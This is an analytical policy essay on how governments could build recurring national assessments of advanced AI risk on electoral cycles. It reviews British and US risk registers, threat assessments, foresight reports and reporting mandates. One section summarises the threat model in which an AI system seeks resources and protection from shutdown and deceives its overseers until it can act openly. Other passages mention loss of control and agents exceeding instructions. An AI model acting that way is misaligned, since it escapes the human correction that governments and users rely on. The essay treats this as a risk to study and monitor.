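# Designing recurring national assessments of advanced AI risk on a fixed electoral cycle

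## What recurring national assessments are, and which AI risks they need to catch

In a recurring national assessment, a government describes the dangers or long-term changes its country faces, and it publishes a new edition at intervals. Governments use these assessments to set priorities and to tell businesses and the public what to prepare for. The assessments differ in how often and when they appear (their cadence), who writes them, and whether anyone has to respond to them. Four kinds offer models for an assessment of advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

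### Four kinds of exercise

A national risk register is a government's published list of serious risks to the country, usually with a likelihood and an impact for each. Britain's current edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026 and is the public version of a classified assessment. It covers 95 risks, from river flooding to cyber attacks on water infrastructure, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The UK Government (2026) explains in a progress report on its resilience plan that each risk's lead department estimates the likelihood and harm of a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible version of the event, and panels of experts under independent chairs then review the estimate. The register has no set publication date. Officials moved to reassessing risks on a rolling basis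 with the previous edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025). A minister gave Parliament an Annual Resilience Statement when the 2026 edition appeared, according to the trade outlet Defence Online (2026).

A threat assessment is an intelligence community's regular report on dangers to the country, mostly from foreign actors. In the United States, a provision next to the U.S. Code's *National intelligence strategy* section requires the Director of National Intelligence to send congressional committees an unclassified report every year by the first Monday in February, and to testify about it in public if they ask. Tulsi Gabbard presented the 2026 edition to senators on 18 March and, in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), described the briefing as a statutory responsibility. The assessment looks only a short way ahead; *ODNI Releases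 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) summarises its contents as the most critical threats of the coming year.

A foresight report looks much further ahead, typically ten to twenty years, and offers trends and scenarios instead of a forecast. *Foresight activities and work on the future*, from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, describes the aim as exploring several possible paths. The Finnish government submits a Report on the Future to Parliament at least once each electoral term. A parliamentary committee then drafts Parliament's formal response, according to the Finnish Parliament's *Committee for the Future* page.

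The last example is the defence review, in which a government periodically re-examines its defence strategy, forces and spending. Tama (2016), in *Maximizing the Value of Quadrennial Strategic Planning*, traces the American version to 1996, when Congress ordered the Pentagon to carry out a Quadrennial Defense Review. The Pentagon completed five between 1997 and 2014, and the departments of homeland security, state and energy adopted the model. Congress has since replaced the review with a national defense strategy. Under the U.S. Code's *Secretary of Defense* section, the secretary must produce the strategy every four years in January, and in other years must report to Congress in February on whether it needs revising.

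| Kind | Example | Cadence | Author | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National risk register | UK National Risk Register | No fixed date; latest editions January 2025 and July 2026 | Lead departments, with expert panels | No set reply to the findings; a minister makes an annual resilience statement |
| Threat assessment | US Annual Threat Assessment | Yearly, due by the first Monday in February | Director of National Intelligence, with agency heads | No written reply; public hearing if committees ask |
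| Foresight report | Finland's Report on the Future | At least once per electoral term | The government, through the Prime Minister's Office | Parliament responds, through its Committee for the Future |
| Defence review | US national defense strategy | Every four years in January, or as soon as possible after a newly elected president's defense secretary takes office | Secretary of Defense | No outside reply; the secretary reassesses the strategy in other years |

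Of these four examples, only Finland's includes a formal written reply, which the legislature makes to the government. None has a strict response duty, which would require the government to answer an assessment's findings publicly by a deadline.

### Acute and chronic risks

The UK Government distinguishes between acute and chronic risks. An acute risk is a distinct event that would need an emergency response, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk is a long-lasting problem that wears down security, the economy or society without a single triggering event. Its examples of chronic risk include climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of AI.

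Risk registers deal mostly with acute risks. British departments estimate likelihood over the next two years for malicious acts and the next five years for everything else, which suits floods and cyber attacks but is too short for a fifteen-year decline. In July 2025 officials therefore added a companion document, the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 chronic risks and uses scenarios and workshops instead of the register's probabilities. Chronic and acute risks also worsen each other. Climate change, for example, makes severe storms more likely. Departments that update an entry in the register must now show how chronic risks, including AI, make the acute event worse.

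### What a fixed electoral cycle is

A country has a fixed electoral cycle when the law sets its election dates, so everyone knows them years ahead. Americans vote for president every four years, on the Tuesday after the first Monday in November, and a president cannot move the date. In the United Kingdom, the prime minister decides when to ask the King to dissolve Parliament, within a limit of five years, so the next general election could come at any time up to August 2029. Finland holds parliamentary elections every four years but allows early ones.

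Whether election dates are fixed determines what kind of deadline a drafter can write. The U.S. Code's *Quadrennial defense review* (2011) section required the Pentagon's review in the year after any year divisible by four, which is the first year of every presidential term. Tama notes that federal agencies must produce a strategic plan by February of a term's second year. In Britain, the prime minister decides when a Parliament ends. In the foreword to the UK Government's analysis of chronic risks, the responsible minister, Pat McFadden, said that the government planned a new edition before the end of the current Parliament.

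### Advanced AI and the risks that build slowly

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose models, together with the agents that companies build on them. An agent takes an instruction in ordinary language and can write and run code, search for information and operate other software to carry it out, with little or no supervision. By December 2026 such systems are part of ordinary work. The Government Office for Science says in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) that the most advanced of them have already transformed software development and cybersecurity. Britain's AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament in October that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 security weaknesses in code from 18 government departments (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Attackers can use the same skill, and he warned that AI is making their work faster and larger in scale.

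Some harm from AI would be acute, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. Slow-building AI risk is harm that accumulates over years, with no single moment that raises an alarm. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how this could happen in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people. A state that relies on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. AI that does the work more cheaply removes the need for people, and with it that reason. They cite oil-rich states, which depend less on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them, as an existing example.

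Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that people would notice this and stop it. Firms that insist on close human supervision lose business to firms that do not. The economy could grow quickly throughout, so the usual statistics would look healthy. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness elsewhere. If governments hand out the profits of AI to people who no longer earn wages, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The argument rests on incentives and historical parallels, and Kulveit and colleagues say that where the points of no return lie is an open research question.

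Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different ending, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a triggering event causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could not recover. She calls this the accumulative hypothesis. In her scenario, set in 2040, years of AI-driven manipulation, surveillance and job losses have eroded public trust and left economies with little slack. A cyber attack then blacks out power grids on three continents, and societies that might once have recovered do not. An entry for the cyber attack in a risk register would leave out most of what caused the collapse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a decline that needs no triggering event, which is even harder to record in a list of events.

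Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts leave out resistance. He argues that they include only feedback loops that make matters worse, whereas people faced with a disruptive technology organise and fight back. He adds that the worst disruption may come from conflict over what people expect AI to do. The objection is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not coordinate, but it is a sound warning against treating the decline as automatic. It also strengthens the case for regular public measurement, since people can push back only against a trend they can see.

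### Three cases

Oversight of AI's own work is the clearest case. A programmer who asks a model for ten lines of code can read them all, but when agents submit hundreds of changes, people read a sample or ask another model to check. At the companies that build AI, this work includes the research and software that go into the next models, so people may also come to understand less about how those models were made. Kulveit and colleagues expect close supervision of AI labour to fail because the work will be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to follow. This can happen without anyone deciding to end human oversight, if each team drops a check that was slowing it down. The most extreme outcome is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct or stop them.

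Dependence grows in a similar way in hospitals, power networks and water companies. The global IT outage of July 2024, which involved the security firm CrowdStrike, was sudden, but it showed how many organisations had come to rely on the same software over the years. British officials drew on it when they added "digital resilience failure" to the 2026 register. AI may deepen this reliance, because it can replace the staff who would otherwise take over when a system fails. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to stop investing in human skills as soon as they foresee automation, even before the machines can do the job. A hospital that hands its scheduling to an AI system can go back to doing it by hand only while someone there still knows how. Narayan said in October that ministers were considering how a bill on cyber security, which covers health, energy and drinking water, could guard better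 against loss-of-control risks.

The remaining case is the concentration of control over AI. Jedlička observes that a handful of corporations dominate leading AI research, and the UK Government treats the dominance of global technology companies as a chronic risk separate from AI. Wealth from AI can buy influence over the rules for AI, which then protects the wealth. Concentration also limits what a government can find out. Narayan insisted that the state could not rely solely on the companies to assess their own products. In the same statement he described weeks of work with the companies and the US government to maintain the AI Security Institute's access to the most powerful models before their release. The institute is a British state testing body with more than 100 specialists. Any national assessment of AI will need similar access, and the companies currently have a large say in granting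 it.

No single company or model is at fault in any of these cases, so they are awkward to regulate. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the risk management therefore has to happen downstream, in how society absorbs AI and whether people's economic needs are still met.

### Why some researchers expect sudden harm

Many researchers think the greater danger would arrive all at once. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis and reconstructs the reasoning from the work of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, among others. In this argument, intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could have almost any aim. Computing power, money and protection from being switched off would help it achieve whatever aim it had. Each gain would make the next one easier, with nothing in the environment to slow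 the process. The system might also deceive its overseers until it was strong enough to act openly, in which case the years before the catastrophe would look uneventful.

The disagreement is largely about whether one system could pull so far ahead that nobody else had time to respond. If it could, an assessment published every four years will not catch the event, but it is useful for making governments prepare beforehand by testing new models and planning for an emergency. If harm accumulates instead, the assessment is useful because readers can compare each edition with the last and see what has changed. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced development for the decisive danger and a network of sector monitors for the accumulative one, and sees no conflict in having both. The two dangers are connected in practice, because a gradual trend can make a sudden event more likely.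 Narayan, for example, expects serious incidents, in which agents act beyond their instructions, to become more likely as people use agents more widely and supervise them less.

### Three design questions and a running example

Anyone who sets up a national assessment of advanced AI has to decide how often and when in the political calendar to publish it, who writes it, and what response it requires. Who writes it determines what information it can draw on, since intelligence agencies see secrets that academics do not, and how much readers will believe it. The required response determines whether anyone has to act on the findings, or at least explain why they have not.

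Suppose Congress wants a public assessment of advanced AI risk timed to the presidential election of 7 November 2028 and to each one after it. The next presidential term begins on 20 January 2029. The assessment has to cover sudden dangers, including loss of control, and the three slow-building cases: shrinking oversight of AI-written code and AI research, essential services' dependence on AI, and concentration of control in a few firms. Everything else is open. Congress could ask for publication before the vote, so that candidates have to take a position, or afterwards, when a new administration is choosing its priorities. It could give the job to the Director of National Intelligence, who already writes the yearly threat assessment, or to people outside government. It would also have to name who must reply. An assessment published in September 2028 would reach one president, but the duty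 to answer it might fall to the next.

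## What existing national assessments have said about advanced AI

Britain and the United States already publish regular assessments that mention AI, and both covered it at greater length between 2023 and 2026. Most of that coverage was about criminals and rival states that might use AI. Officials have written much less about harm that accumulates, and they have rarely quantified it in a way that a later edition could repeat.

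### AI in the UK register since 2023

The UK National Risk Register first featured AI in its 2023 edition, according to the technology news site Tech Monitor. In the *Foreword*, Deputy Prime Minister Dowden (2023) wrote that technologies such as AI were transforming the world and bringing both risks and opportunities. The register described AI's risks as both chronic and acute, with more harmful misinformation and weaker economic competitiveness as examples, but did not give AI its own scored entry. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, explained that it had left out chronic risks to keep the register usable for emergency planners, and that the government was setting up a separate process for those risks.

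The reasoning is sound, because a page on the future of work doesn't help a flood planner estimate how many people may have to leave their homes. But the separate process for chronic risks took almost two years to produce anything public. The January 2025 register covered all the chronic risks together in two pages, and the UK Government did not publish a full assessment of AI until the Chronic Risks Analysis that July.

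In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios for AI loss of control. In the Cabinet Office's reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis did not say whether it would. He said that officials kept every risk under review, that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that another department's AI risk register covered loss of control.

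The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced seven new risks in the July 2026 edition, including interference in democratic processes, "digital resilience failure", and cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. It describes the rapid spread of AI as the background to the cyber attacks. Neither the announcement nor the official guide to the register mentions loss of control. In the guide, the UK Government still classes AI as a chronic risk, and the only worked example of AI affecting other risks is cyber attacks, which AI can make faster, more efficient and easier for newcomers to launch.

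*Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that officials gave all three of the new cyber attacks a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact, which means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. These scores do not separate out AI's contribution. If officials raised a score in a later edition, a reader could not tell whether AI had made attacks easier, hostile states had become bolder, or analysts had found better evidence.

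The digital resilience entry comes closest to one of the slow-building cases, the dependence of essential services on AI. Officials expect a digital resilience failure to shut down communications, transport, border control and financial systems, among others. Muncaster reports that they put its likelihood anywhere from 1% to more than 25%, and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. The likelihood could therefore grow tenfold and stay within the range. The entry also covers only a single outage, so readers cannot tell from it whether hospitals and water companies had kept enough people who could work without the software in the years before.

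*The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office progress report published the same day, says a little more. Its single paragraph on the subject states that AI and other new technology bring "large, overlapping risks to the UK's economy, jobs, and social trust", then turns to cyber attacks and deepfakes. The report promises to keep exploring the challenges and refers readers to the Chronic Risks Analysis, then a year old, for more detail.

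### The AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis

That analysis covers AI more fully than the other British documents do. Its four-page entry concentrates on frontier AI, which the UK Government defines as highly capable models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The entry covers biased decisions, attackers who corrupt training data, fraud, disinformation, child sexual abuse material and job losses. A diagram connects AI to other risks, including the design of biological weapons.

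The entry does not discuss loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its instructions. The closest it comes is a remark in the definition that rapid advances could outpace safety measures. The dangers it then lists all come from people misusing AI, flaws in its data, or the economic effects of its use. Two of its three examples of mitigation, the AI Security Institute and a new Laboratory for AI Security Research, deal with the security of advanced AI, so officials plainly had the subject in mind.

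The entry does not name an owner either, whereas every risk in the National Risk Register has a lead department. It lists organisations that do relevant work, but the introduction to the analysis warns that the listed mitigations may not represent current policy. Lead departments have a duty to consider chronic risks, which means AI is considered when they assess, for instance, an attack on a water company, but this duty does not make any department responsible for finding out whether people still check the work that AI does.

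In the entry, officials highlight one measurement, saying that the computing power companies use to train AI models doubles every three to four months. They cite a 2023 review of Britain's computing needs by an independent panel, but the figure is probably older. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the computing power behind the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that collects data on AI trends, later estimated that the doubling time for more recent models was closer to six months.

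Over a four-year electoral cycle, computing power grows about 65,000-fold if it doubles every three months, about 4,000-fold if it doubles every four months, and 256-fold if it doubles every six. An official who copied the old number into a new edition would fail to report that growth had slowed a lot. Training compute is also of little use for assessing the three slow-building cases, because it shows how quickly companies are scaling up their models but not who supervises those models or depends on them.

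The analysis of those cases is uneven, and is strongest on concentration of control. Officials write that frontier AI tools tend to belong to global technology companies, which adds to those companies' power, and that the companies' dominance in turn gives them more money to develop AI. A separate entry on dominant technology companies includes a figure from Britain's competition authority showing that two companies held 70–90% of the UK cloud computing market in 2023. A later edition could repeat that measurement, but it covers rented computing and storage, and a firm could lead in cloud services without controlling the best AI models, or the reverse.

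Officials discuss reliance on digital platforms in a separate entry, but in the AI entry they mention deskilling mainly as a possible benefit, because it may open some jobs to people with less training. But deskilling is a loss for a hospital that may one day have to manage without its AI system. Officials also note that automation could reduce income tax receipts, but they do not raise the further danger that Kulveit and colleagues see in a state that needs its taxpayers less.

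Officials call it crucial to monitor AI's effect on employment, but they give no data series for doing so. They say nothing about the oversight of AI-written code or AI research.

It may be a little unfair to expect indicators from the analysis, because officials present it as a snapshot and much of its opening guidance explains how a business or council could use it in a workshop. One suggested scenario combines ransomware that criminals design with AI and a shortage of staff who could defend against it, which is a good example of a slow problem making a sudden one worse. The analysis is useful for thinking about risks, but it offers very little that would show whether AI risk had grown by the next edition.

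### The AI risk register that outsiders cannot read

The other register that Jarvis mentioned belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a written answer to Parliament, states that the department introduced the register in 2023 and set up the Central AI Risk Function, a team of policymakers and AI experts, to maintain it. The register identifies individual AI risks to national security, the economy and society. According to an earlier DSIT answer, the team finds an owner in government for each risk. On paper, this register has an owner for each risk and a place for loss of control, both of which the Chronic Risks Analysis lacks.

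The UK Government intended to let outsiders see its risk register. In February 2024, its *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* promised consultations on the register with regulators, academics, civil society and industry. When a member of Parliament asked how many risks the register contained, DSIT (2024) described who ran it and said that publication would begin in spring 2024. A general election that July brought in a new government. In December, a member of the House of Lords asked whether ministers still intended to introduce the register, and DSIT's reply began with the history of the team that maintains it. Jarvis described the register's scope in 2026 without pointing to a published copy, and DSIT does not appear to have released one.

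Other answers from the same period suggest that ministers do not rely on the register much in public. Eight days after Jarvis's reply, the AI minister, Narayan, answered a question about what assessment his department had made of advanced AI risks across government. His answer, DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), refers to the National Security Strategy and the AI Security Institute but not the register. Another member had asked what arrangements existed to coordinate departments' preparations for loss of control. DSIT's reply cited the institute's research on whether models could evade human control and a fund of up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems to the goals people set for them. Both are worthwhile, but neither sets out what each department would do.

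A third question was whether all departments shared one definition of loss of control, and DSIT began its reply with the same two sentences it had used to answer the question about coordination. The House of Lords Library, which prepares briefings for members, notes that both the present government and its predecessor have acknowledged the risk. It adds that the risk is hard for policymakers to reduce because it is uncertain how likely loss of control is, what form it would take and when it might happen. The Library describes the difficulty fairly, and this uncertainty is also a reason to write down a shared definition early.

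Some of this may need to stay secret, because a full list of weaknesses would help attackers and companies may share information about their models only in confidence. Britain has already dealt with the same problem for the National Risk Register. Dowden wrote that officials had removed information from its classified original only for specific reasons, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. They could treat the AI register the same way. Until they do, outsiders cannot tell which of the three slow-building cases, if any, it tracks, or check later ministerial action against it, including the measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

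### AI in the US threat assessment

AI has become more prominent in recent editions of the annual threat assessment from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions. The 2024 edition covered AI's economic effects, its possible use in developing chemical weapons, and its potential use by authoritarian governments for fake content and mass surveillance. The 2025 edition concentrated on Russia's use of AI on the battlefield and China's plan to become the most influential AI power by 2030. The 2026 edition gives AI a larger role and describes it as a force that shapes many other threats.

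Defense One found hardly any mention of election interference, disinformation or the spread of autocracy in the 2026 report, although senior officials had raised all three at the 2024 hearing. It notes that the Trump administration closed or cut back government work against misinformation in those two years. Outsiders cannot tell whether the danger had receded, the agencies had changed their minds, or the subject had become unwelcome. Dropping a topic without explanation is a serious defect for readers who want to follow a risk over several years. Four months after the report, the UK added interference in democratic processes to its register.

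The AI section of ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) is less than two pages long and mainly covers competition between countries. ODNI argues that leading in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage, that other powers' progress threatens that advantage, and that China is the most capable competitor. The section also describes how militaries have used AI in recent conflicts to influence the choice of targets and speed up decisions.

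ODNI discusses human oversight twice. It writes that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines", and later that military and intelligence uses of AI need careful engineering before wide deployment to reduce the risks of autonomy. Both statements are about what should be done. ODNI does not assess how much control people have now, or whether that has changed from a year earlier.

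The same assessment tracks change in other areas with some precision. It reports more than 38,000 deaths from synthetic opioids in the twelve months to September 2025, a fall of nearly 30%. It projects that the number of missiles able to threaten the US homeland will rise from about 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The AI section has no comparable figure, and the only date in it that a later edition could check is 2030, when China aims to be the global leader in AI. Other agencies had already counted the overdoses, and intelligence agencies have counted missiles for decades, but nobody had given ODNI a count for AI.

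This is hard to fix within the assessment itself, because it looks only one year ahead and deals mostly with foreign subjects. A decline spread over ten years will rarely look urgent in any one edition. The assessment's remit clearly covers a Chinese laboratory overtaking an American one, but probably not an American company that stops reading the code its own agents write. Its coverage of concentration is similarly limited. ODNI notes that only a few regions can make advanced chips, which is a strategic weakness for the United States, but does not discuss how few companies control the leading models. If Congress gave the 2028 assessment to ODNI without changing its instructions, two of the three slow-building cases could easily be left out.

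### Global Trends and the RAND assessment

The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts who now work under the Director of National Intelligence, published a long-range foresight report called *Global Trends* roughly every four years, around the start of a presidential term, until the series ended. In the January 2017 edition, the council warned that automation and AI could change industries faster than economies could adjust. The last edition, *Global Trends 2040* (2021), listed "runaway AI" as an existential risk alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. The council considered such events improbable, hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for.

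An American intelligence publication raised loss of control, in substance, two years before the UK register mentioned AI. But the analysts gave it only a few words in a passage on existential risks. Most of what they wrote about AI concerned jobs, surveillance, warfare and the advantages that leading countries would gain. They did not return to loss of control, partly because each edition presented new scenarios for a new horizon and the council did not score the old ones.

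The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of risks of global catastrophe, and to report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works closely with the US government, produced the assessment and published it in 2024. It covers AI along with nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts.

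RAND treated AI mainly as something that could make other catastrophes more likely. It also considered that AI might destabilise economies, governments and critical infrastructure, and could end in human disempowerment, in which people lose the ability to shape their own future. This is closer to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues than anything in the yearly threat assessment. RAND had no earlier edition to compare with, so it could hardly have tracked a trend.

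The ten-year interval is a bigger obstacle. It may be reasonable for supervolcanoes, whose danger changes very little in a lifetime, but AI changes much faster. ChatGPT had been public for less than a month when the president signed the act, and the second report is not due until the end of 2033, after the 2028 and 2032 presidential elections. A decline in human oversight of AI could begin and end between two reports.

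### Which slow-building cases the documents track

To track a risk, officials have to measure something the same way in successive editions, so that readers can see whether it has changed. None of the documents contains such a repeated measure for any of the three cases. The table gives the closest thing in each.

| Document | Oversight of AI-written code and AI research | Essential services' dependence on AI | Concentration of control in a few firms |
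|---|---|---|---|
| UK Government, National Risk Register 2026 | Nothing in the guide or announcement | Scores for sudden digital failures and cyber attacks | Nothing in the guide or announcement |
| UK Government, Chronic Risks Analysis 2025 | Nothing | Reliance on digital platforms, in a separate entry | Discussion of AI ownership; a share of the cloud market for 2023 |
| DSIT, AI risk register | Unpublished; includes loss of control | Unpublished | Unpublished |
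| ODNI, Annual Threat Assessment 2026 | A call for humans to keep control | General remarks on AI's growing impact | Competition between countries; chip production in few regions |
| National Intelligence Council, Global Trends 2040 | "Runaway AI", in a list of existential risks | No repeated measure | No repeated measure |
| RAND, catastrophic risk assessment 2024 | Human disempowerment, as a possible outcome | Damage to infrastructure, as a possible outcome | No repeated measure |

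The published assessments include figures on a slow-building risk when another body already collects them, as Britain's competition authority does for cloud computing. The register scores dependence only when it appears as a sudden event, because its method can only score events. No other body measures oversight of AI's own work, and it doesn't appear as a sudden event. None of the published documents uses data on how much AI-written code a person reads before it goes into use, or how much of an AI company's research its staff could still explain. Only the companies would have these figures, if anyone collects them, so a new assessment would have to obtain them before it could report a trend.

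## Writing the legal mandate

A government that wants those figures in every edition will probably need a law requiring them. The mandate, the part of the law that orders the assessment, has to specify who reports, on what, to whom, by when, in what public form and for how many years, and what happens if the report is late.

Most mandates specify some of these terms and rely on goodwill for the rest. For the yearly threat assessment, Congress named the author, the committees that receive it, a due date and an unclassified form, but set no consequence for missing the deadline. Gabbard presented the 2026 edition six weeks late. A delay like that does little harm to an annual document, but it could make an assessment useless if it was meant to reach voters before an election.

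### How Global Trends ended

The US National Intelligence Council published seven editions of its foresight report, Global Trends, between 1997 and 2021. It did so by custom, as no statute required an edition, set a publication date or guaranteed public release. A small unit on the council, the Strategic Futures Group, prepared the report.

The next edition was due in 2025. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* explains that intelligence staff spend months on each edition under the outgoing administration, and that the council has usually published it in the first months of the new one. A draft therefore already existed when President Trump's second term began, and Gabbard, his new Director of National Intelligence, could decide whether to publish it. In August 2025 she abolished the group and cancelled the edition, and the council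 never published the draft.

ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the reorganisation gives Gabbard's reasons. Her team reviewed the draft and concluded that its writers had broken professional tradecraft standards (the rules on sourcing, uncertainty and objectivity that intelligence analysts have to follow) to promote political aims at odds with all of the president's national security priorities. ODNI added that the group had neglected its purpose and that "deep state" officials had used it for partisan ends.

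Former officials gave a different explanation. According to Straight Arrow News, they told The New York Times that the report's material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's messaging in favour of fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, denied that Global Trends had ever pursued a political agenda and warned that without the report the country could be less prepared for threats such as climate change.

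The tradecraft charge could be true. But ODNI released neither the draft nor the review, and its fact sheet gives no example of a violation, so outsiders cannot check it. The complaint about the president's priorities is a poor reason to cancel a foresight report. An honest report on the next twenty years will sometimes describe problems that the current president does not care about, and much of its value comes from doing so. An administration committed to building AI quickly would have a similar motive to withhold a chapter on declining human oversight of AI.

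Gabbard could end Global Trends without asking Congress, because Congress had never asked for the report. ODNI used milder language about the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Congress had created by law. The fact sheet calls the centre redundant, but describes "refocusing" it and moving its core functions to other offices. The practical difference may have been small, since the centre lost most of its work. Still, a later director who wants to restore the centre could cite the statute, while anyone who wants to revive Global Trends would have to recruit a new team and gather the data again, which Straight Arrow News expects to be difficult.

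### Required by law, and still late

A statute is better than custom for securing regular reports, but American presidents have ignored many reporting statutes. Since 1986 the law has required the president to send Congress a national security strategy every year, and a new president must send one within 150 days of taking office. The Congressional Research Service's 2013 review, *National Security Strategy*, found that presidents submitted one in 12 of the 14 years from 1987 to 2000. George W. Bush and Barack Obama each submitted two in eight years, and later strategies came out in 2017, 2022 and 2025. President Trump's 2025 strategy was due in June and came out in December.

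That makes seven strategies from 2001 to 2025, one for each presidential term. Congress asked for a yearly report, but presidents settled into a four-year rhythm without any change in the law. This is encouraging for an assessment on an electoral cycle, because presidents seem willing to produce a document of this kind once a term.

The strategies also left out some of what the law requires. Congress asked for an assessment of risk, which the Congressional Research Service takes to mean the gap between what the strategy needs and what the country plans to have. The Service found that recent strategies generally did not address risk directly, which shows that a president can submit the required document and still omit its hardest part.

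The Quadrennial Defense Review had a better record of meeting its deadlines. The 1996 law ordered a single review, and Congress made the duty permanent three years later. The Pentagon delivered all four of the reports due by 2010 on time, and a fifth in 2014. This was probably because the review fell once in each presidential term and had a single responsible official, the Secretary of Defense, whose budget the same committees had to approve. The problem was again the content. By 2013 Congress had amended the mandate in six separate defence acts, and the report had to address 16 specific points. The Congressional Research Service found that the reports rarely if ever specified the number and type of weapons platforms needed, and typically did not rank defence objectives.

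Congress replaced the review with the national defense strategy in a law passed in December 2016. The secretary must now give the committees a classified document with an unclassified summary. Classification may help the Pentagon be candid about its priorities, but it gives the public less information. The Pentagon had published its reviews in full but released only a short summary of the 2018 strategy.

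The Department of Homeland Security has a similar duty but did much worse. A 2007 law requires it to review homeland security every four years. It published reviews in 2010 and 2014. The third was due at the end of 2017 but appeared in April 2023, more than five years late, so an entire presidential term passed without one. In the nine years between the second and third reviews, AI advanced from programs that could label photographs to ChatGPT.

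The National Climate Assessment also had a legal deadline, but the Trump administration undermined the assessment long before it was due. The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires the federal government to assess climate change and its effects at least every four years. The fifth assessment came out in November 2023, so the sixth was due in late 2027. In April 2025 the administration dismissed the nearly 400 experts who had volunteered to write it, telling them it was re-evaluating the assessment's scope in accordance with the 1990 act. At the end of June it took down the website that held the earlier editions.

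In 2025 the administration had not yet missed a deadline, so opponents could hardly argue that it had broken the four-year rule. By the time it misses one and they can make that argument, a new team may need years to catch up.

Courts can help once a deadline has passed, but slowly. The George W. Bush administration missed a climate assessment due in November 2004, and environmental groups sued. In 2007 a federal judge in California ordered the government to publish by the end of May 2008, and it did, three and a half years late. But in 1998 a federal appeals court declined to review reports that the executive branch was required to send Congress on migration from Pacific islands, reasoning that such reports have no legal effect of their own.

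Congress also cancels reports. In a 1995 law it ended a long list of periodic reports, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would repeal "certain report and briefing requirements". This is reasonable, because agencies produce many reports that nobody reads. But an assessment of a slow trend will often look like one of those reports, especially in its first edition, when there is nothing to compare it with.

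### What Congress has ordered or proposed for AI

In October 2026 President Trump named four officials, including Jay Clayton, now the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new White House body called the "Super Intelligence Force". It will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and infrastructure providers. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the body has no statutory authority or budget and answers to the president and his chief of staff. Any regular report it produced would therefore depend on the president's support and be as easy to end as Global Trends.

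Congress has so far ordered one report on where advanced AI is heading. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior Pentagon officials by 1 April 2026. The committee grew out of a U.S. Congress bill (2025) from Senator Mike Rounds, which had the same deadline. It must forecast the development of AI, assess what rivals might do with it, and propose a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist. It must meet at least every three months, and the deputy secretary must send Congress its findings by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part.

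Besides rivals' progress, the committee must assess how AI will affect commanders' oversight of their missions and whether people can still override the systems. This comes close to covering the case of shrinking oversight, but only within the armed forces. The section does not cover AI companies' own research, hospitals and water companies, or the concentration of control.

The report may turn out to be of little use. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and that it might meet only three or four times before the report is due. They worry that busy principals will delegate the work to subordinates who write something just good enough to satisfy Congress. As of 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline for setting up the committee, they had found no public material indicating whether the Pentagon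 had done so.

The law doesn't require the department to tell anyone, so its silence doesn't prove that it missed the date. A neighbouring provision, section 1533, requires a briefing to Congress within 30 days of each major milestone, starting with the creation of a team to assess the Pentagon's AI models. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that the same rule could have applied to the steering committee. Without it, Senator Jim Banks had to write to the defence secretary in March to ask for a briefing.

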